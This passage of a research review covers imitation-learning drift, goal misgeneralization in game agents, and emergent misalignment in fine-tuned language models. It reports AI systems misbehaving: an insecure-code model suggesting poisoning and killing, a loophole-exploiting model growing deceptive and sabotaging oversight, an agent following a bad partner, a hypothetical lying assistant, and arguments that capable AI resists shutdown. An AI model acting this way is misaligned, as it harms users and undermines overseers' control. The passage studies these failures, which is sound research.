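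DAgger assumes that a demonstrator is available throughout training and can give the right action for states they didn't choose to enter. It also needs a task that can be restarted. When the kart fell, the game put it back in the middle of the track, but a real car that falls into a ravine can't be reset this way. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) points out that all earlier formal work on imitation relied on such restarts, and designs an imitator for environments that never restart.

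DAgger is also mathematically guaranteed only to find a policy nearly as good as the best available one on the collected states, so it can't help much if every available policy is poor there.

### When plain cloning is enough

For more than a decade, the T²ε bound was a standard argument for corrective labels. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that plain cloning can do better than the bound implies. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which most developers already use. This loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gave to the demonstrator's action.

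Suppose the developers have n recorded drives and choose among |Π| candidate policies, and R is the most that the total cost of a drive can be. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, Foster and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The length T appears only through R. If every step can add a penalty of up to 1, then R = T, and a drive twice as long needs about twice as many demonstrations for the same accuracy. Under the older analysis, it would need four times as many. If the worst outcome has a fixed penalty however long the drive is, a longer drive needs no more demonstrations than a shorter one.

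The proof works with whole drives. The sum of the logarithmic penalties over a drive measures how probable the policy makes the entire drive, whereas counting wrong actions treats each step separately. The chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator at some point in a drive is the same whichever of them is driving, because they behave identically until then. The T²ε bound remains correct for a given ε, but Foster and colleagues show that good training on long drives can make ε smaller than people had assumed.

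Foster and colleagues' result requires that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's exact policy, and that the same learned parameters be used at every step of the drive. Under those conditions, no method can do better in general, even if it can consult the demonstrator. In tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the imitators' shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. The demonstrators in those tests were trained policies, which another network can probably copy more exactly than it can copy a person. The kart experiment almost certainly did not meet the first condition, because a person's steering is not a linear function of the colours of 475 pixels. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that such mismatches may explain why corrective labels help in practice.

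Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee works by keeping the imitator in familiar states on most drives. On the rest, only the cap on total cost limits what the imitator does.

### Why steering is harder than choosing a word

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so an imitator will hardly ever match the correct angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this undermines both earlier analyses, which count an action as either right or wrong. With n examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the correct angle and still be counted as wrong every time.

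They then proved a much worse result, which holds even when the system is stable, meaning that the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, and the demonstrator is smooth and predictable. In some such tasks, every smooth, deterministic imitator trained only on recordings can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the task's length. Their lower bound on the error grows by a factor of 1.05 per step until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps that is a factor of about 130, and over 200 steps about 17,000.

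The proof uses two possible vehicles that are both consistent with the recordings. A steering habit that steadies one destabilizes the other, so the learner may adopt the wrong habit for its vehicle. Leaving the controls alone would be safe in both, but the demonstrator didn't do that. In a simulation of such a system, random or zero control inputs did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end.

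This is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid it. Plain cloning works if the demonstrations cover the possible states widely enough, which Pomerleau's shifted images roughly achieved. More complex policies, including those that commit to several actions at a time, can also avoid the worst case. But if the system itself may be unstable, no method that uses only recordings can avoid exponential growth in error.

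### What happens in current robots

Action chunking is now standard in robot learning. The robot looks once, predicts a short sequence of actions, and carries out some or all of it before looking again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that in stable systems, long enough chunks stop errors from growing with the length of the task.

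The practical gains from chunking are large. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies on 90 simulated household tasks. Policies that chose one action at a time succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, compared with 89.2% for those that used chunking. On a harder set of 51 tasks, *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) reports success rates between 0.5% and 9.8% for six single-step methods.

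Lazzati and colleagues also tried policies that chose each action from an observation several steps old, and these reached 94.0% on the 90 tasks. Old observations help because they date from when the robot had drifted less, so they look more like the training data. Chunking works partly for the same reason, but on a tool-hanging task, delay alone recovered only about half of the gain from chunking.

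Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that drift is a smaller problem for cloned robots than copying a demonstrator who uses memory they lack. A person often pauses before grasping something. A policy that sees only the last two images can't tell how long it has been pausing, so it may hover indefinitely. In a simulated furniture task, compounding error mattered a good deal with 100 demonstrations and much less with 200 or more. Three rounds of corrective labels, in a variant of DAgger, fixed missed insertions. They did not fix cases where the robot kept lining up a table leg without picking it up, because the demonstrator who gave the corrections also relied on memory the policy didn't have.

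In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested drift directly by adding a small error to a robot's action and measuring whether the error grew. Neither finishing the planned chunk of actions nor replanning from a new observation reliably shrank the error. This suggests that current policies still don't recover dependably.

Learned agents can acquire the ability to recover with help. *Recova* (2026) describes a system that asks for a human demonstration when it has no suitable way to recover. Further training with DAgger on real robots raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%, and separate recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. Some of the gain from DAgger may have come simply from having more data. *RoboRecover* (2026) adds that one policy may usually recover from a state in which another usually fails. A lost robot can therefore sometimes still recover,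 and corrective labels help most when recovery is possible.

### A near crash with no bad aim

In 1991 Pomerleau was testing a self-steering Humvee when it approached a bridge and swerved. He grabbed the wheel in time to avoid a crash. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, he later worked out that the network had been using roadside grass to find the direction of the road, and the bridge had no grass.

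The new scene caused this failure, rather than an accumulation of small errors, but it was just as unintentional. A network like ALVINN turns one image into one steering direction. It has no memory and cannot predict the results of its steering, so it is hard to see how it could have been trying to hit anything. Although the swerve was benign in this sense, it could have killed someone if nobody had been at the wheel.

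ALVINN lacked bad intentions more because it was simple than because the person it copied had good ones. Cloning does nothing special to stop a larger network from staying skilled off the road and using those skills to cause harm. The bounds don't rule this out either, because they count departures from the demonstrator's actions regardless of their purpose. A clone that swerved in confusion could have the same ε as one that swerved to hit a pedestrian.

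## A game agent that runs past the coin

A cloned driver that drifts off the road usually drives worse from then on. Other agents stay skilful in unfamiliar situations but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The best-known example comes from a simple video game.

### The CoinRun experiment

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning. The network's only input was the pixels on the screen. It received 10 points for touching the coin, which ended the level, and nothing for anything else. A program generated 100,000 different levels, so the network could not succeed by memorizing routes. But in every level the coin was at the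 far right, next to a wall.

After 200 million steps of training, the agent was good at reaching the coin in such levels. Langosco and colleagues then tested it in levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

They plot how often this happened, without giving a number, and compare it with how often the agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Even an agent that can't see the coin will sometimes bump into it on the way. The trained agent missed the real coin less often than this baseline, so it may have been slightly drawn to the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with their own agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found no such attraction. Their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not.

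Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for the coin far more reliably, and a larger share helped further. Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and their agent then found coins anywhere in the test levels.

Training on 100,000 levels with varied terrain taught the agent to cope with new terrain, but it learned to seek the coin only when the coin's position varied too.

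### Mazes, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. They trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese anywhere in a small region around the corner during training did not fix this. The agent stopped relying on location only when the region was quite large.

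In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. In test mazes with a red line and a yellow gem instead, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines.

In a third game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

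### How to tell a wrong goal from lost skill

An agent that dies or gets stuck in a new level has lost its skill, which researchers call a capability failure. To separate this from a wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. The path may come from an agent pursuing some reward function R, or from a "device", a fixed rule d that reacts to what is in front of it and has no goal:

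p_agent(τ) = sum over all R of p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over all d of p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η is the probability given to each reward function or rule before seeing the path. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new setting but p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

They checked this definition on a small grid, using paths they constructed themselves. One walker always took the shortest route to where the goal used to be, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. Another wandered at random unless it came across a memorized route, and the method gave it a probability of about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

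Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that applies to any learned model. A model is capable of a task if it needs only a little further tuning to do it well, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal without any further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with a different one. The CoinRun agent plausibly qualifies, since reaching a coin halfway through a level takes the same running and jumping as reaching the end. The definition does not require the model to have a desire or to represent a goal internally.

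### The agent that followed a bad partner

One of Shah and colleagues' examples is especially similar to training an agent to follow an overseer. In a simulated 3D world, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It earned points for correct visits and lost points for incorrect ones. During training, it often shared the world with an expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot left. It received no reward for following the bot, although its training included a side task of predicting where the bot was.

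Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the wrong sphere next. The agent followed it and kept losing points. Its input included its recent rewards, so it had the information to notice the problem. It could have stopped following the anti-expert and looked for the correct order by trial and error.

They also tested what happens when the agent loses its skill, by turning its view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Incompetence was much safer in this game. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, whereas the agent that skilfully followed the anti-expert scored far below zero.

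The bot demonstrated the task but did not set the rewards, so the comparison with an overseer is imperfect. But an agent can easily learn to follow whoever is present instead of learning why that person was worth following. A table-clearing robot that learned by copying a careful parent might also copy a toddler dropping pills into the bin.

### Why the training data did not settle the goal

Shah and colleagues give a small worked example of how two goals can fit the same data. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It gives each flight a score,

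score = a · cost + b · stops + c · night

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and it looks for values of a, b and c that explain what Alice chose. Alice's real values are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. In one of her past choices, she could take a non-stop night flight costing 7, a night flight with one stop costing 4, or a day flight with one stop costing 8. Their scores are −10, −12 and −13, so she took the non-stop flight.

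The values 1, −5 and 2 describe somebody who likes expensive night flights, but they give scores of 9, 1 and 3, so they predict the same choice. They also fit the other choice in the assistant's data, where the only non-stop flight was again at night. An assistant that learns these values makes no errors on its training data, but it can pick the flight Alice would like least from a new list.

In CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end likewise earned the same reward in every training level. The data could not favour either goal, so which one the agent learned depended on the network's random starting point and on which patterns the training method finds easiest to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or can be achieved more often, as keys were compared with chests. More generally, *You Are What You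 Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and concludes that standard tests of behaviour cannot provide enough assurance of safety.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the training data distinguishes it from the right one. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collected apples for points and shields for protection against monsters. It trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. It sometimes earned points for eating apples but never for picking up shields, so the data contained the information it needed. But in 200-step games, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. The agent had destroyed the monsters itself, so, like the drifting car, it created its own distribution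 shift. Training on 100-step games fixed the problem.

### How better skill can make the result worse

In the two-part planner that Ngo and colleagues describe, better predictions can make the planner more effective at pursuing the wrong goal if its scoring part is biased. Suppose the table-clearing robot is such a planner, and its scoring part gives a point for every object that leaves the table, including pills. If its predictions are so poor that half its grasps fail, it removes the pills in about half its attempts. If its developers improve only the predictions, it removes them every time.

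Ngo and colleagues argue that a system capable enough to understand what its developers want may still not adopt that goal, because a system does not choose its own goals in training. Gradient descent selects them for low error and for properties such as simplicity, and a goal can have both without being the one the developers intended.

### Whether abilities carry further than goals

Some researchers expect this gap between skill and goals to widen as AI improves. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system becomes highly capable in fields far from its training but its good behaviour does not carry over to them.

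Soares reasons that a system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different training tasks, much as a person can learn the same arithmetic from many different piles of apples. These tasks therefore all push a system toward general competence. But general competence can serve almost any goal, and no equally strong force pushes a system toward the goal its developers want. Competence may also work against the restraints they added, because staying switched on is useful for nearly any goal. His main analogy is human evolution, which selected people for reproduction, although people later invented condoms.

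*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a recent essay written at Goodfire AI, adds that models tend to correct errors in their own skills. Suppose a model has picked up the false rule that answers to problems with logarithms start with a 2. When it uses the rule to design a bridge, the bridge doesn't perform as expected in simulation, and the model can trace the error and drop the rule. Now suppose it has also picked up a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice this desire, but nothing in the outside world will show that it is wrong, and any decision to change it will rest on what the model already values. In a simple example of this, the agent that followed the anti-expert could see its penalties, but they did not change what it pursued.

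Quintin Pope disputes how much evolution can show. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he argues that the sudden jump in human ability had causes specific to evolution. One of his reasons, as Steven Byrnes describes it in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), is that the jump happened because humans pass on far more of what they learn than other animals do, whereas language models already learn from humanity's accumulated knowledge and so have no similar jump ahead of them. Byrnes thinks this leaves out the ability to judge which new ideas make sense and to keep building on them. An AI system with that ability would keep discovering options that nobody considered when training it, and each discovery would take it further from its training.

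There is also an argument that goals generalize further than abilities. A system that is robustly motivated to be helpful can try to help in a wide range of situations, including ones where it lacks the skill. A commenter on Byrnes's review adds that a goal stated in terms of concepts should generalize further than one tied to raw sensations, and that language models have the concepts. Byrnes replied that to say "robustly" is to assume what is in dispute, and that observing the models of 2025 could not settle it.

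The argument that skills repair themselves seems sound, but it applies most strongly once people have stopped giving feedback. While a system is still being trained, people can often repair its goal too. In CoinRun, this took only a few levels in which the coin had been moved.

### Doubts about the evidence

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, called the evidence for goal misgeneralization speculative. All the examples she found were demonstrations rather than failures of systems in use, some relied on crude differences between training and testing, and none had caused real harm. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples provide little evidence of how often the problem would arise otherwise.

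It is also unclear whether these agents have goals at all. Researchers observe that an agent runs to the right and describe this as a goal. Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, said in an interview that Hadshar cites, "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something." The difference between a goal and a heuristic matters little for predicting what the CoinRun agent will do in the next level, but it matters more for the larger fears, because an agent with a habit of running right has no reason to find a way around someone who blocks its path.

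A wrong goal can also look like a lack of skill. Hadshar describes a program that learned to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. One can describe it as good at detecting rulers or bad at detecting cancer. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that the pneumonia detectors that did worse at new hospitals can be viewed as having the goal of identifying the hospital. That uses the word "goal" very loosely, and "lack of skill" seems the more natural description.

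Hadshar concludes from such cases that if a badly wrong goal usually makes a system fail at its job, developers will notice and won't release it. That safeguard works only if the failure appears before release. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that arranges Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and learns to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever she prefers. No test at the time would reveal the difference. Once the pandemic begins, the assistant keeps urging her to eat at restaurants and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease.

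### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Developers can fix the CoinRun agent by moving the coin in some levels, but only if they know that the coin's position is the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find such levels automatically. They use a quantity called regret:

regret on a level = best possible score on that level − the agent's score on it

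If mazes are scored from 0 to 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in only 1% of the training mazes, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score may well produce this agent. If it is then used in mazes where the cheese is nearly always elsewhere, it can lose almost the whole score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever the share of training levels that expose the mistake is no larger than the shortfall in average score that training tolerates.

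Their alternative is to minimize the agent's largest regret. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese has moved, so the adversary keeps supplying them. In principle, an agent that can see the whole level could have zero regret everywhere. If training gets within ε of that ideal, the agent's regret is at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it meets later. This worst-case guarantee covers skill as well as goals, but only for levels that the developers' program can generate.

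They tested the idea in three simple grid games, two with cheese and one with keys and chests. In two of the games, agents with ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels were revealing. In the third, the threshold was about 1%. In the game with the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method they tried worked when 1% of the levels were revealing. The best method combined an adversary that edits levels with exact knowledge of the highest possible score, and it worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

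The best possible score is rarely known exactly outside such games. When the adversary estimated it from the best score the agent had reached, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. High scores are hard to reach by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimates were too low and the adversary did not select the levels that mattered. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels, and someone must be able to create those levels.

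OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from a different approach for language models. Training on documents meant to encourage good behaviour had an effect on tasks similar to the training material, but the effect faded on tasks less similar to it.

### A malign failure without malice

The agent that followed the anti-expert was not benign, because it used its skill against its designers' wishes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues count these experiments as examples of what Christiano called malign failures, even though nothing about the CoinRun agent suggests malice and running past a coin harms nobody.

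The experiments cast doubt on the step in Christiano's plan from a benign overseer to a benign agent. The rewards in CoinRun were correct in every level, so a better-intentioned overseer would not have helped. Christiano did require robust training for this step, and CoinRun shows that ordinary training on varied levels can fail to be robust even in a simple game.

The evidence gives mixed support to his hope that inspectors could find the fault inside the network. The CoinRun network had a second output, the critic, which estimated how many points the agent could still expect. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, but whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. This could have shown an inspector that something was wrong. But the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the end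 wall, which suggests that the agent's goal was to reach the wall and stay there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent instead ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far.

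## Language models whose trained traits spread to new domains

The CoinRun agent kept its skill in new levels but pursued the wrong goal, although its designers had rewarded the right one. Language models can fail more broadly. A model trained to do harm in one narrow task may also become harmful on subjects that the training never covered, while its answers stay fluent and well informed. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since learned to predict some of it. In 2026, a group at OpenAI reported that good behaviour can also spread between subjects.

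### The insecure-code experiment

Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which means further training a finished language model on a small set of examples. In early 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

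Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how the team found the result by accident while studying what models can report about themselves. They asked the fine-tuned model to rate the security of its code and its own alignment, and it gave scores of 15 and 40 out of 100. The researchers then tried everyday questions and got violent answers unlike anything in the training data. When a user complained about her husband, the model suggested poisoning him. When asked for its wish, it said it wanted to kill humans who were dangerous to it.

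The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a small set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The lower figure is fairer because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Betley's team picked the small set after seeing which questions gave interesting results but fixed the larger set in advance. Neither figure estimates how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the questions give a model an opening to express bad views if it has any.

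Betley's team used several comparisons to narrow down the cause. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning almost never gave misaligned answers, and neither did models fine-tuned on secure code, so training on code was not enough to cause the change. "Jailbroken" models, fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code model did. The insecure-code model also still refused to provide a recipe for napalm, so it had not simply lost its habit of refusing.

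In the most informative comparison, the assistant wrote insecure code because the user had requested it for educational purposes. Models trained on these examples showed no emergent misalignment in the original tests. This suggests that models learn from the apparent reason for the flawed code as well as from the code itself.

### Skill and harmful intent in the same answer

A model has to know what is poisonous to suggest poisoning someone. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, checked more systematically whether such models keep their abilities. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. GPT-4o then scored the answers to Betley's eight selected questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers:

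| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Costa and Vicente also gave the models 228 questions from a knowledge test that covers 57 subjects. Training on insecure code caused no statistically detectable drop in any of the four models' scores, and the largest estimated drop was about 2.3 percentage points. At least in what they write, these models fall into the cell of the skill-and-intention table that people fear, in which a model keeps its skill but loses its good intentions.

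The fine-tuned models did play characters more crudely, though. Costa and Vicente had them answer a morality questionnaire, on a scale from 0 to 5, as 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. Harmless fine-tuning on secure code therefore accounts for part of the change.

The misaligned models were also inconsistent. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that the same model sometimes gives a nice response and sometimes a malicious one. An agent with a fixed bad goal would probably pursue it more consistently.

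In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define emergent misalignment in a way that separates intention from skill. A change counts only if fine-tuning caused it, both the prompt and the harmful content lie outside the subject of the fine-tuning, and it reflects a real change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. They tested eight models and 13 harmful datasets with 3,202 prompts, and compared nearly every harmful fine-tune with one trained on the same prompts with good answers. The models trained on good answers showed almost no increase in misalignment.

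Domingues and colleagues also found that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. Their test covers eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hallucination. Hallucination, which means stating falsehoods as fact, fits awkwardly with the others because a model can do it through lack of knowledge, without bad intent.

### How easily narrow training spreads

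In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of bad advice in each of several fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, and more so than insecure code did. A model fine-tuned only on the car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect.

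Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones. This is a concern for Christiano's plan, which relies on an overseer's scores to pass on good intentions. Wang and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and the model became misaligned well beyond the subjects it was trained on. An honest overseer who knows little about cars might also reward wrong answers, so a benign failure in the overseer could in principle produce a malign agent.

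Real overseers should do better than a grader that always prefers the wrong answer. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, the outcome depended on the share that was incorrect. When they fine-tuned models on data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In a more realistic test, they let a model exploit loopholes in the scoring of real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

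Fine-tuning on well-intentioned data can also cause some misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that people had posted to chemistry questions. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results are more reassuring. They repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 openly available models, training each open model twice. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Other groups have produced the effect in much smaller models, often by training them on bad advice, so there is probably no firm size threshold.

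The misalignment also appeared late in training, after the models had mostly learned to write insecure code. In seven training runs that ended in misalignment, the last safe checkpoint had acquired 93% of the coding skill on average. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid the problem by stopping early. This works best if someone is already testing for misalignment outside the task, because it doesn't show up in how well the model performs the task.

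### Which prompts the misalignment reaches

A model fine-tuned on insecure code misbehaves on some unrelated questions and not on others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this pattern is partly predictable before the fine-tuning begins. When a language model reads a prompt, it represents the prompt internally as a long list of numbers. Li and colleagues took these numbers from the original model for each test prompt, took the average over all the fine-tuning prompts, and computed

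distance = 1 − cos(a, c)

where a is the list for the test prompt, c is the average for the fine-tuning prompts, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

The experiments used six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and four fine-tuning datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 822 real user prompts for "evilness". Prompts farther from the fine-tuning data received less harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly reversed and 0 means they are unrelated. Before fine-tuning, the average was only −0.07, so the fine-tuning created the pattern.

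The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the harm scores within groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the layer of each network that predicted best, although many other layers showed the same trend. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, so open-endedness may explain part of the result.

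Zhang and colleagues predicted alignment scores on individual questions from the models' internal representations of the prompts before the harmful fine-tuning. In two models with 32 billion parameters, the predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fit. The method needs the fine-tuned model's answers to other questions, so it can't predict scores before the model is fine-tuned.

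The form of the training data matters as well as its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice or conversation versions, which are closer in form to the test questions.

Distance no longer predicted how harmful the answers were when Li and colleagues made small changes to a prompt without changing its meaning. Some of these changes greatly altered the harmfulness of the answers, but its correlation with distance was between −0.23 and +0.07. A more detailed predictor, fitted to the harm scores of other prompts, achieved correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. A developer can therefore estimate roughly which subjects are at risk, but not whether a particular wording is safe.

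### How one trait changes others

Developers also want to know which traits will change together. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised 24 traits one at a time, including cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking, and measured how the other 23 changed. They tried four methods: instructing the model to show the trait, giving it eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning it on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning with the trait as the reward. They tested Qwen3.5-9B both before and after its training as an assistant, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

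The spillover from trait A to trait B is the change in the model's score on B when A is raised, divided by the typical spread of scores on B. In the median run, the average spillover was about a quarter as large as the change in the target trait.

The best predictor of spillover from fine-tuning was the result of the same experiment on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Instructing the same model to show the trained trait gave a correlation of 0.58 and required no training. Predictions from Claude Opus 5.5, which knew the definitions of the traits but not the results, reached about 0.35, and correlations between personality traits in humans reached 0.32. Spillover from reinforcement learning on the same model had a correlation of 0.42 with spillover from fine-tuning, so the way developers instil a trait affects what else changes.

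Fine-tuning for some harmless-sounding traits also increased harmful ones. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 units and punitiveness by 0.62. Fine-tuning for virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, but they list these effects because each was positive in all three models. An overseer who rewards a trait that sounds good could therefore make a model worse in ways the reward doesn't measure.

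Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied values that developers actually want. They took 66 from the constitution that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote to describe how its models should behave. They trained four base models on 49 of these values one at a time, using two training methods, and tested all 66 in scenarios where two values recommend different actions. If a model's score on a value rises from a to a′, they measure the effect as

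G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives G = 0.5. For a fall they divide by a instead, so a complete loss of the value gives −1.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict G from how similar two values are. Similarity between their written descriptions was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applies each value reached 0.45. The maximum is about 0.89 for any method that treats the effect of A on B as equal to the effect of B on A. People who choose values by reading their descriptions therefore can't easily foresee what else the training will change.

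Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked how far a single trait travels from one subject to another. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively. Let p be how often a model shows the trait on the subject of its training, and q how often it shows it on another subject. They found that

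Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is a function that stretches percentages near 0 and 100, turning 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. For a given pair of subjects, such as medicine and home repairs, roughly the same α and β fitted all five models. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery.

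Common training choices, such as a lower learning rate or shorter training, mostly moved a model along the line, so they reduced the spread by weakening the trait everywhere. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope β for unsafe advice. From medicine to home repairs, β was 0.37 when only the last three layers were trained and 0.63 when only the first three were. If α were 0.5 and a model gave unsafe advice on 98% of medical questions, so that Φ⁻¹(p) was about 2, the predicted rate on home repairs would be 89% with the lower slope and 96% with the higher one. Flattery spread almost completely regardless of which layers were trained.

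### Reinforcement learning for beneficial traits

Emergent misalignment shows that bad behaviour can spread from narrow training, so good behaviour might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness about uncertainty, care with irreversible risks, and corrigibility.

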